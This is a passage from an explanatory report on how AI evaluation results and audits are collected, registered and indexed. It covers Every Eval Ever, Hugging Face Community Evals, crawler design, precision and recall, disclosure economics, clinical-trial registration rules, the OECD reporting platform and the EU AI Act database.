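OpenEval follows much the same procedure, with converters, an automatic check, a pull request and a brief review, but each of its entries is a single question with the responses that various models gave and their scores. The collection has more than 225,000 questions and 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks. Keeping the responses makes errors easier to catch, because anyone can score an answer again and compare the result with the recorded score. However, OpenEval leaves out most published results, because they are only totals. Its format makes the contributor's name optional, and the sample entry on its website is from "Anonymous".

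The hospital buyer from earlier would find CHAI's registry of vendors' Applied Model Cards more convenient than 200,000 benchmark results, since each card describes a product on sale. But vendors choose what to report, and the registry has no obvious place for results they dislike, which Every Eval Ever can include. A buyer would want both sources and would have to match them by hand, because the cards describe products while the benchmark results are for models.

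Ecosystem Graphs, which researchers at the Stanford centre behind HELM launched in 2023, was an attempt to make such connections. Its curators wrote the entries for datasets, models and applications themselves, and recorded which depended on which. Readers could look up Microsoft's Bing and see that it relied on GPT-4. The project didn't need the companies' cooperation, and one team could keep the entries consistent. But the curators had to find every new product and model change themselves. Products now change models every few months, often without notice, and a small academic team would struggle to keep up.

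### Who does the work, and who pays

Submitting a converted log takes little time, so the people who run the directory do most of the work. They write converters, rewrite them when a harness changes its log format, review submissions and answer complaints. Every Eval Ever rewards substantial contributors with co-authorship of its papers. This suits academics, who need publications, but gives company engineers much less reason to take part.

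Even widely used projects can run short of money. By September 2025 Inspect Evals had more than 90 tests, and its users included AISI, the American government's testing centre CAISI, METR and RAND. In *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal on the charity site Manifund, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to keep the project running while it looked for longer-term funders. The users spend far more than that on testing, but none of them was obliged to fund the project.

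Every Eval Ever also depends heavily on Hugging Face. EvalEval names the company as one of its three hosts, with the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. The company's site holds the data, handles the pull requests and runs the accounts behind the check mark. Anyone could copy the public data elsewhere if the company changed its terms or lost interest, but moving the organisations' accounts, the review discussions and the links from model pages would be much harder. The arrangement is reasonable for a young project with little money, since the alternative was probably no directory. A regulator or hospital that plans to rely on the records for ten years should keep its own copy.

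### A clearinghouse for audits

Audit reports fit poorly in a repository of scores, and their holders have less reason to submit them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would act as an intermediary between developers and auditors. At present, developers either test their own models or choose the firm that does. NPR describes a lopsided relationship between AI companies and outside evaluators, who have no uniform rules to follow.

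The proposed clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay fees, which would help new firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit so a developer could not shop for a lenient one. The memo compares this with financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors of public companies.

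The memo favours private auditors under public supervision over a federal agency. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise, and that private auditors would be better protected from political pressure. That concern is fair, but it also applies to the clearinghouse. An administration that wanted a favourable audit could try to influence which firms were accredited or which one was chosen.

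The memo's four recommendations concern oversight, accreditation, funding and the assignment of auditors. They do not include a public directory of audit reports, so a buyer could trust an audit more under this scheme and still be unable to read it.

A directory would be easy to add, though, because the clearinghouse would know about every audit it assigned before the work began. It could publish a list with the model version, the auditor, the date of assignment and the date of the report. Everyone could then see if an audit that began in March still had no report in December. Every Eval Ever and CHAI cannot offer this, since they list only the tests that somebody chooses to submit. The list would still leave out any developer that had not opted in.

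## Indexes built by collecting published files

A crawled index could also list the audits of developers that stayed out of a federal clearinghouse, as long as someone had published the reports online. The difficulty for its operators is finding the documents and reading them correctly.

### From web address to index entry

Suppose a university group wants to index every published test result for OpenAI's models. Its software, called a *crawler*, first needs web addresses. It can follow links from a few pages that a person has chosen, such as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. It can also query a search engine, as Mamirov and colleagues' pipeline does, or request a full list of addresses from any site that offers one. All of these methods miss some results. A search for "GPT-6.2 Astra", for example, would probably not find the *Nature Medicine* study of ChatGPT Health.

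A well-behaved crawler first reads robots.txt, a file where a site's owner states which pages automated visitors may collect. The crawler then downloads each document and stores it with the date and a hash, which will later show whether the file has changed.

The software then has to turn each document into fields. The leaderboard converters that Batzner and colleagues describe for Every Eval Ever include one that reads a spreadsheet file from AlpacaEval, one that reads a JSON file from the ARC Prize, and one that copies the whole code repository of a coding benchmark. These converters are reliable until the publisher changes the format. When that happens, a converter that stops working does less harm than one that keeps running and reads the wrong column.

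The software also has to decide which entries describe the same model and the same test. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.843 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond, which is part of a set of very hard science questions called GPQA. Evaluation Cards attaches a description of GPQA to this score and so gives the size of the test as 448 questions. Diamond has only 198. The score is 167 right answers out of 198, and no whole number of right answers out of 448 would produce it. The description is accurate for GPQA, but it would mislead readers about the size of this test.

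Hugging Face's benchmark leaderboards sort models by score and by default show only base models, according to its *Evaluation Results*. A hospital considering a model adapted for medicine might therefore not see that model. Listing results for the exact version and use first would serve buyers better.

Finally, the crawler returns to each address to look for changes, such as OpenAI's correction of the HealthBench scores in its GPT-6 Astra card.

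The losses at each step compound. If finding, downloading, extracting and matching each succeed for 90% of results, and the failures are unrelated, the index contains 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the results.

### Where publishers can put a file

Publishers can save crawlers most of this work by putting a file at an address agreed in advance. RFC 8615, a 2019 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, reserves the folder /.well-known/ on every website for such files. One of them, security.txt, lists a contact for reporting security flaws. RFC 9116 standardised it in 2022 and requires it to include an expiry date. A crawler with a list of 500 AI companies' websites could check them all with 500 requests.

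The leading AI developers don't publish model cards this way. The five documents that Mamirov and colleagues read in December 2025 were on five unrelated sites, and four of them were PDFs. xAI's file name begins with a date, and Anthropic's address contains a string of 16 seemingly random characters, so nobody could work out the next card's address from the last one.

Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers also publish their documentation as JSON, but they don't specify an address for it. The evalcard.md file that Dhar and colleagues proposed has a fixed name, but it belongs in a model's GitHub repository, which many commercial models don't have. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, the operator of an AI agent publishes a file at a fixed address, /.well-known/agent-card.json, that describes the agent's skills and how to connect to it. The same arrangement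 would suit test results. Each company could keep one file that lists each model version with links to its cards and audits, and evaluators such as AISI could keep their own.

Publishers can also add hidden labels to an ordinary web page for software to read. Schema.org, a vocabulary that the big search engines launched in 2011, supplies labels for details such as a page's title, author and date. Google's Dataset Search, which opened in 2018, finds datasets by collecting pages with these labels. It covered about 25 million datasets when it left its test phase in 2020, so the method works at scale. The publisher has only one document to maintain because the labels are on the page that people read. But the crawler still has to find the page, and the labels can contradict the visible text. The Schema.org type for datasets also has no dedicated field for the harness or the model version. Batzner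 and colleagues count Schema.org among the standards that have improved data documentation, but say that evaluation reporting remains fragmented by comparison.

The third option is a file in a code repository. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub record every change and let programs list their contents. On Hugging Face, a model card is the README.md file in the model's repository. It begins with fields that the site's software reads, including the licence and the base model, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. The base-model field lets an index link a compressed copy to its original without treating them as the same model, which Evaluation Cards' matching rules fail to do.

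A file in the model's repository is probably best for models that people can download, since the repository already exists. For a model offered only as a service, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, a fixed address on the company's own site would make more sense.

### Hugging Face Community Evals

Model cards on Hugging Face have long been able to include scores that software can read. The first format followed that of Papers with Code, a site that ran leaderboards for research papers and could import the scores directly. Meta closed Papers with Code in 2025, but the scores are still in the model repositories, where another index can collect them.

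In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced a simpler format, which its launch announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), presented as a way to bring together scores already public in model cards and papers. The company acknowledged that the system would not stop developers from training on test questions.

The owner of a benchmark puts a plain-text file called eval.yaml in the benchmark's repository. The file must contain a name, a description and a list of tasks. Those fields alone don't show a tester how to run the benchmark, but the file can also contain a full specification of the test. The example for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions, includes the instructions for the model and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader.

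Hugging Face then has to add the benchmark to an allow-list. The list started with four benchmarks and has since grown to include others, such as the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The examples in Hugging Face's documentation cover knowledge, mathematics and coding, so a hospital looking for results on clinical safety would find little.

The scores themselves are in the models' repositories, in a folder called .eval_results. This sample file is adapted from Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, with comments added and the link left out:

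```yaml
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa       # the benchmark
    task_id: diamond          # which part of it
  value: 76.1                 # the score
  date: "2026-03-19"          # when the test ran
  source:                     # optional evidence
    url: (link to the model card)
    name: Model Card
    user: your-username
```

Submitters can also add notes, but the format has no field for the scale of the score, and Hugging Face's own examples use different scales. The checklist gives a GPQA score of 76.1, while *Evaluation Results* gives 0.412. Software that sorted the raw numbers would rank a model with 0.9, meaning 90%, below the model with 76.1. The examples also name the task differently, as "diamond" and "gpqa_diamond", although the name has to match the one in eval.yaml. If the submitter leaves out the date, the site uses the upload date, so an old test can look new.

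Anyone can add a score to anyone's model by opening a pull request, and the score appears on the model's page while the request is still open. Four badges tell readers more about a score:

- *Verified*: the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect AI, and a cryptographic token proves it.
- *Community*: somebody submitted the score in a pull request that is still open.
- *Leaderboard*: the score has a link to the benchmark's leaderboard.
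- *Source*: the score has a link to logs or another outside source.

The verified badge is much stronger evidence than EvalEval's check mark, which shows only who sent a result. It makes it very hard to pass off an invented score as real. However, Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes such results as "independently verified", which overstates their independence, because a developer can run its own test on the service with settings that favour its model. By Hugging Face's definition, the community badge applies only until the model's author accepts the pull request. After that, readers would need to check the source field or the file's history to learn that an outsider had supplied the score.

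Other indexes can collect all of this easily. A program can request the list of official benchmarks, the leaderboard for one benchmark or every score for one model. Each leaderboard entry identifies the file and pull request it came from. Hugging Face also publishes a single file that combines scores from many benchmarks.

### Who can remove a score

A model's author can remove an outsider's score by closing the pull request, and can hide results on the model's page. Benchmark maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard, for instance if they doubt its reported results. The model then disappears from all of the benchmark's tasks, lower-ranked models move up, and the model's page stops showing its results on that benchmark. Maintainers can restore the model from a menu of hidden models. The documentation doesn't require authors or maintainers to give a reason, and it doesn't mention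 telling readers that a score is missing.

Someone must be able to remove results, because anyone with an account can post a score and some scores will be wrong. A model's developer is well placed to spot a faulty test, but it also benefits from removing a low score whether or not the score is accurate. A developer that closes every critical result is in effect refusing to have those results listed. Every Eval Ever handles disputes better because its maintainers flag a contested record and leave it in place.

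A closed pull request normally stays in the model's discussion list, where a determined reader could still find it. Every Eval Ever also keeps the full record of any score that came from it, and the model's author can't change or remove that record. This is a good reason to submit a critical result to both places.

### Copying results from Every Eval Ever

The EvalEval Coalition provides a converter that copies Every Eval Ever records to Hugging Face. It covers MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K (a set of school-level maths problems). The user chooses one collection of records, and the converter downloads them, checks their hashes and picks out the scores on those benchmarks. Before it posts anything, it reads every score file on each model's page and in the open pull requests, and compares the scores by benchmark and task. It then gives each score one of four labels.

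| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| already_present | The model's page or an open pull request has the same score | Both show 76.1 on GPQA Diamond |
| score_conflict | There is a different score for the same benchmark and task | The page shows 76.1 and the record has 71.4 |
| missing_hf_model | The model has no repository on Hugging Face | A model that its developer sells only as a service |
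| ready | None of these applies | The page has no GPQA score |

The user can inspect the new files and a report of the problems. The converter opens pull requests only after the user types "OPEN PRS" and a short message. Each new score links to the full record, which includes the harness and settings if the tester recorded them.

Comparing by benchmark and task prevents the same score from appearing twice under different file names. But the label for conflicts can hide disagreements. If a developer posts 76.1 for its own model and a university later measures 71.4, the converter flags the university's score for attention, and the page keeps showing only the developer's figure unless someone follows up. The disagreement is probably the most useful thing a buyer could learn from the two sources.

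The third label excludes many of the models that people use most. Hugging Face stores scores in each model's repository, so it has nowhere to put a score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has no repository there. The hospital's buyer will have to look for the score on Evaluation Cards.

Converting a record also takes more than copying the dataset's name, the evaluation's name, the score and the test date into the matching fields. For the Kimi K2 Thinking record, those values are "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond", "GPQA Diamond", 0.843 and a date in April 2026. The first two don't match the names in Hugging Face's sample file, and the score is on a different scale. Each benchmark therefore needs its own translation rules, which may be why the converter covers only four.

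### Extraction with language models

Most model cards are free text, and people have begun to use language models to extract facts from them. The pipeline that Mamirov and colleagues built relies on a majority vote of three models. If each model were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right at least 97% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

In practice the gain is smaller because all three models read the same search results. If the search misses the system card, all three will probably answer "absent". Mamirov and colleagues do not compare the labels with human judgements, so the real accuracy is unknown.

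*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) presents a more careful method for producing descriptions of benchmarks. The software gathers material from a catalogue of benchmarks, Hugging Face and the benchmark's research paper, which it converts from PDF to text. A language model uses this material to write a card on the benchmark's purpose, method and limitations. The software then splits the card into individual statements, finds the passages most relevant to each one and scores the statement from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the sources support the statement, near 0 that they contradict it, and about 0.5 that they don't settle it. Statements with low scores go back to the language model or to a person for correction.

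This should catch most invented facts, but not omissions. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions in Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass the check. A mistake in the benchmark's paper would pass too, because the software checks each card against the material it was written from. Hofmann and colleagues do not report how accurate the finished cards are, but Evaluation Cards uses them. In June 2026 it had one for 211 of its 635 benchmarks.

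Language models can also write model cards. *MetaGAI* reports that CardGen, a 2024 system that draws on repositories and papers, showed that automatic writing can make documentation more complete. However, completeness is a weak measure, because a language model can also fill a field by guessing the missing detail.

Deciding which numbers to collect from research papers is also difficult. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) recorded by hand all 3,568 results in 43 machine-learning papers. An earlier dataset from the same papers included only the 295 best results, about 8% of the total. An index that collected only the best results would give a flattering picture of most methods.

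Of the 3,568 results, 1,919 were for baselines, existing methods that authors compare with their own. Software that misses this distinction could present a paper's figures for a rival's model as figures the rival reported, or count a reprinted score as a new test. The distinction isn't always clear to people either. Timmer and colleagues describe a paper that calls a method a baseline in the text but labels it "Ours" in the table.

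### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well an index has collected results. *Recall* is the share of the published results that the index contains, and *precision* is the share of the index's entries that are correct. If G is the set of results in the documents and M is the set of entries in the index, then |G ∩ M| is the number of results that appear in both, and:

recall = |G ∩ M| / |G|

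precision = |G ∩ M| / |M|

Suppose a developer's system card contains eight test results for a model and an evaluator's report contains two more. The software extracts five entries from the system card, one of which belongs to the previous model, and two correct entries from the report.

| | Results published | Entries extracted | Correct entries | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 8 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 80% |
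| Evaluator's report | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| All results together | 10 | 7 | 6 | 60% | 86% |
| Average of the two documents | | | | 75% | 90% |

Timmer and colleagues calculate both measures for each paper and then average across papers, as in the last row. This gives a short report as much weight as a long system card, and here it makes the software look better than it is. The third row is more useful to a buyer who wants to know how many of the results are in the index.

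Both measures also depend on what counts as correct. If the software reads a score accurately but records the benchmark as GPQA instead of GPQA Diamond, a strict count would treat the entry as wrong. Timmer and colleagues count each distinct result once, so a duplicate of a correct entry doesn't affect precision, though it would still mislead someone counting tests.

Recall of this kind does not account for documents the crawler never found. If one such report contained four more results, the index would hold 6 out of 14, a coverage of 43%.

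Accepting doubtful matches often raises an index's recall but lowers its precision, because it brings in both more real results and more wrong ones. A hospital looking for safety problems should prefer high recall, because its staff can open the source and discard a wrong entry but can't discover a missing one. A researcher averaging thousands of scores needs high precision, because they will not check each score.

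### Common failures

PDFs cause a lot of the difficulty in collecting results. A PDF typically stores the position of each character on the page rather than the rows and columns of a table, so the software has to work out which number belongs to which model. Charts are even harder to process, since some don't print the numbers at all. Batzner and colleagues point out that research papers, the most common source of evaluation results, are not machine-readable.

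Some sites block crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Site owners mostly want to keep out companies that collect training data, but the same rules could block a crawler that gathers safety documents. The index should record that the site blocked access, because a blank entry would look like a missing document.

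Software can also extract a number correctly but attach the wrong meaning to it. A program designed to record one score per benchmark might pick either of OpenAI's two HealthBench Professional scores for GPT-6 Astra, and it could easily attribute one model's results to the other when processing the GPT-6.1 Terra addendum.

Errors spread when indexes copy from one another. Every Eval Ever took 162,616 runs from alphaXiv. If 2% of them contained a misread number, the repository would have about 3,250 wrong scores, which could then appear in Evaluation Cards.

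### Collecting compared with submitting

Crawling can cover more than a registry can, including developers that ignore registries, a university that published a critical result and moved on, and old models that no longer have anyone to represent them. It costs little and applies the same rules to everyone. An index that fails is also fairly easy to replace, because the original files stay with their publishers, as they did when Papers with Code closed.

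Submission is better than crawling for recording information that isn't in the published document. A crawler can't find an unpublished temperature setting, the exact model snapshot or who paid for an audit, and it can't record that a confidential report exists. A submitter can supply these details or mark them as withheld, and can correct mistakes later. Publishers may not know that a crawled entry exists.

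The two methods work well in sequence. An index could crawl first, draft an entry for each document and send it to the developer or evaluator for correction. Checking the draft would take them a few minutes. If they didn't reply, the entry could stay in the index, marked as unconfirmed.

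## Why developers register without being obliged to

When an index sends a developer a draft entry, the law often doesn't require an answer. An entry takes staff time and may put a weak result next to a rival's strong one. Economists nevertheless have an argument that almost every developer should take part.

### Silence as bad news

The argument goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, and recent theory such as *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) builds on them. A seller knows its product's quality and can prove it. Buyers cannot see the quality but know the seller can, so when a seller stays silent, they suspect bad news and offer less. The better of the silent sellers can then earn more by publishing the facts, which leaves a worse group silent and makes buyers even more suspicious. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

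Suppose AI models range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no developer discloses anything, every model sells for 50. A developer whose model is worth 80 will therefore publish its results and charge 80, and every other developer with a model worth more than 50 will also publish. The remaining models are worth 25 on average, so their price falls to 25, and developers with models worth between 25 and 50 now gain from publishing. The price of an undocumented model keeps halving, to 12.5, then 6.25, until the only developer that hasn't disclosed is one whose model is worth nothing.

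Now suppose that disclosure costs 10, in staff time and lost commercial secrets. Call the cut-off t, so that developers below t stay silent. Their models are worth t/2 on average, and a developer exactly at the cut-off earns the same either way:

t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20

Developers whose models are worth less than 20 stay silent. Buyers can't tell these models apart, but they correctly infer that the models are worth 10 on average and pay that price.

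It does fool them if some readers fail to draw the inference. Suppose half of the readers assume that a silent developer is average, at 50. The price of an undocumented model then lies halfway between the two groups' estimates:

t − 10 = (t/2 + 50)/2, which gives t ≈ 47

Nearly half of developers now stay silent. Their models are worth about 23 on average and sell for about 37. The same calculation with other numbers gives these cut-offs:

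| Readers who assume a silent developer is average | Cut-off if disclosure is free | Cut-off if disclosure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| A quarter | 20 | 36 |
| Half | 33 | 47 |
| All | 50 | 60 |

A registry could shorten its forms or help readers notice gaps. Halving the effort of registering lowers the cut-off from 47 to 40, while halving the share of credulous readers instead lowers it to 36. The difference is small and depends on the invented numbers, but it suggests that simpler forms alone will not bring in the weaker developers.

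*From Design to Disclosure* lists a further obstacle, which is doubt about whether the seller has any evidence to show. Take 200 developers, of whom 100 never ran a safety test and cannot prove that they didn't. Disclosure is free and every reader is alert. The silent group contains the 100 untested developers, whose models are worth 50 on average, and the t tested developers below the cut-off:

t = (100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t), which gives t ≈ 41

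Tested developers below 41 can hide among the untested ones. A public list of audits and their start dates, such as a federal clearinghouse could publish, would make this harder.

### How readers treat missing information

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

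Senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones. How much they hid depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were right. Hiding bad numbers worked because receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank message unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

Professional buyers may interpret a seller's silence better than laboratory subjects did, but they rarely get the feedback that helped those subjects. A hospital that buys an undocumented model, for example, seldom finds out what an unpublished test would have shown. A VoxEU column on the experiment advises policymakers to help customers interpret such silence.

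Evaluation Cards does something similar. Each model's page has a badge with the share of expected details that somebody has reported, for example "36%, 14 / 39 reported", according to EvalEval's guide for developers. The badge shows the gaps to readers who would not have looked for them. But according to the same guide, only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of the test setup, so a gap there reveals little about any one developer.

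The strongest sellers may also choose not to disclose. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which in 2011 let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with poor grades posted less, as the theory predicts, but among those with an A, the best were less likely to post than the weaker ones. The most likely explanation is that some good restaurants didn't post to show that they didn't need the certificate. A famous AI developer might ignore a registry for the same reason, and readers could not distinguish it from a developer with something to hide.

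The basic argument also treats quality as a single number, but a developer has dozens of results and can publish only some of them. Suppose it has ten scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, which average 50. If it registers only its best three, they average 85. Readers who would be suspicious of a missing entry see that the developer has one. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A careful customer would want to know why he brought that chart. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) makes the same point about model cards and benchmark results, which suppliers can select to highlight strengths and under-report safety risks and other limits.

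Developers make many of their voluntary disclosures for marketing reasons, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. A registry that accepts whatever developers choose to submit will probably also contain less about risks.

### The medical journals' rule of 2005

The best-measured example of an incentive that got people to register comes from medicine. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a clinical trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The committee had power only over people who wanted to publish in those journals. The rule applied from July 1, 2005, and trials already under way had until September 13 to register.

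Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the American government's registry before and after the deadline. The total rose by 73%, from 13,153 on May 20 to 22,714 on October 11. Most of these were treatment trials, and the increase among them varied greatly depending on who ran the trial.

| Who registered the trial | May 20 | October 11 | Increase |
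|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 18-fold |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3-fold |
| US federal bodies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1-fold |

The rule almost certainly caused most of this. Weekly registrations jumped around the September deadline. American law already required companies to register some drug trials, but 45% of the trials companies added in those months fell outside that category, compared with 4% of those already registered in May. About half of the trials added by universities and similar bodies took place outside the United States. Academics probably reacted most because their careers depend on publishing in journals.

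Part of the jump came from a one-off backlog of trials that had started before the rule. Even so, the registry passed 40,000 trials in April 2007 and was adding more than 200 a week, according to the editors' own review, *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), which also reports that scores of other journals had adopted the policy. Growth was less steady in a Japanese registry. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found the same peak in September 2005, followed by about two and a half years with fewer than 40 new trials a month.

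The rule did less to improve what the entries contained. Companies could leave blank the field for a trial's main outcome measure, and did so in 24% of the trials they registered in those months. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. In the mandatory field for the drug's name, some companies entered phrases such as "investigational drug". Merck did this for 91% of its drug trials in May but had corrected nearly all of them by October. Public attention may have helped, but Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline still had many vague names. The operators of an AI registry with optional fields for the harness and settings should expect the same range of behaviour. The journals also asked only for a trial's plan, and sponsors have often reported the results late.

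Enforcement was strongest in the journals that made the rule. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* found that, in a sample from November 2010, 38 of 39 trial reports in the committee's member journals printed a registration number, compared with 95 of 190 in non-member journals that followed its guidance.

Researchers rejected for breaking the rule can usually publish in another journal. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 that had not been properly registered in advance. Most had been registered late, by a median of 193 days. Other journals eventually published 88% of the 176, and 62% of the published ones appeared in journals that claimed to follow the committee's recommendations. The study included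 only trials with registration problems, so it doesn't show how common late registration is.

### Model cards and platform tools

For years, developers could upload a model to Hugging Face without a card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, about 43%, had cards in October 2022. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, because the teams behind popular models also have more time to write cards.

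The contents of the cards fit the theory reasonably well. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 47% had an evaluation section. The limitations and evaluation sections are the most likely to contain bad news, though they also take more work to write than a list of training settings.

To test whether model cards increase downloads, one of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had none or only a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart, then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload with those of 92 similar models whose pages they left alone.

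In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24, 2022, within three weeks of both uploads. The average rise across all 42 models is about 12%, nearly all of it from the second batch. The result is encouraging for a developer who can spare 40 minutes, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a larger trial.

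Software defaults had a clearer effect. Only 639 cards, or 2%, had a section on environmental impact, and in 542 of those the text matched a template from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, Hugging Face tools that build a model and write part of its card. The other 97 made up 0.3% of all cards. At that rate, very few of the 542 would have had the section without the template. The tools measured carbon emissions automatically, so developers only had to leave the section in place.

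Newer figures look much better, but they are not comparable with the older ones. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in nearly all of their 100 cards, but they counted a topic wherever it appeared, while Liang and colleagues looked for a section about it. Coverage is still uneven, since more than 80% of the newer cards had nothing on interpretability (how far people can explain the model's decisions).

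### The OECD's reporting platform

Organisations can also report publicly on how they follow the voluntary code of conduct that came out of the G7's Hiroshima process in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a platform for these reports in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Participants describe how they assess and manage the risks of their AI. The reports cover an organisation's practices, not the test results of particular models, and the OECD publishes them without checking them, so filing one is much less risky than registering a bad score.

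Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon (Digital Policy Alert, *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, 2025). All thirteen filed in 2025, although Amazon's report came out on October 31, more than six months after the first deadline. Twelve other organisations filed without pledging at the launch.

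Organisations kept their pledges less often in the second round. When the OECD launched a simpler version of the form in May 2026, it announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to use it (OECD (2026)). By November 19, about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's public list. Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that did not. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi were not named as pledging but filed reports.

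The list has 35 reports for 2026, up from 25 in 2025. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks had promised to file again but had not yet done so, although Amazon's first report was then barely a year old. AI21, an Israeli developer, did not renew either. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers filed in neither year.

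Ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026 were French, and no French organisation had filed in 2025. The OECD had launched the new form in Paris, during France's presidency of the G7, at an event organised by the industry group Tech7. Attention from the host government and a trade body probably brought in these firms, many of them small. This attention moves to another country with the presidency each year, and the renewals in 2027 will show how much of the effect lasts.

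Pledges are hard to evaluate because companies may promise only what they already plan to do. The perfect record of 2025 came from thirteen large companies that had pledged at the launch. The 2026 group was larger and included more small firms, which had less to lose by forgetting. Neither round had a comparison group.

### Comparing the levers

The journals' rule has the strongest evidence, with a large rise in registrations at a known date and the biggest response from the people who most needed to publish. Software defaults clearly affect the few fields that a program can fill by itself. For pledges there are only counts, which fell from thirteen out of thirteen to fewer than half. The download experiment found a reward for developers in one of two batches.

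Journals and conferences could similarly refuse AI evaluation papers whose results lack a registry entry. University researchers would probably comply, but journals have little influence over the largest developers, which publish their own system cards.

Defaults would influence anyone who uses the software. With Every Eval Ever, a person still has to run the converter and upload the file. If the harness wrote the record at the end of every run and prompted the user to send it, more records would arrive, with the real settings. A harness can record the temperature and date of a test, but not a model's limitations or who paid for an audit, so people would still have to write the parts that developers most often leave out.

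Purchasing conditions are the incentive most likely to persuade companies to register, because companies want sales, but there is the least evidence that they work. The Ontario guide for health-care buyers is only advice, and there is no count of the documents it has produced. The closest measured case is again from Japan, where from April 2007 researchers had to register their trials in a Japanese registry before they could apply for certain health ministry grants. Registrations in UMIN-CTR nevertheless stayed flat until the middle of 2008. A grant condition binds only new applicants, so its effect may have come too slowly to show.

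A single hospital cannot set contract terms for OpenAI, but a group of large health systems might be able to. The group could also measure the effect of such terms at little cost by requiring a registry entry in a random half of its tenders for a year, then counting how many vendors in each half had one.

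## Registration required by law

A law can apply to every company that sells in its territory, including those with the least to gain from an entry, whereas a purchasing condition applies only to vendors who want the contract. The European Union (EU) has passed a law to create a central public database of AI systems, China's internet regulator lists the chatbots it has cleared, and California requires developers to publish safety information on their own websites. The EU's plan is the most ambitious, but as of December 2026 its database has no entries because the European Commission, the EU's executive, has not opened it.

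### Who has to register in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and the triage of emergency patients. *Article 49*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the *provider* of an Annex III system to register itself and the system in the EU database before putting the system on the EU market. The provider is whoever developed the system or sells it under its own name. Providers outside the EU have the same duty under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

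Public authorities that use an Annex III system must also register their use. Private companies don't have to, so a job applicant could learn from the database that a CV-screening tool exists, but not which employers use it.

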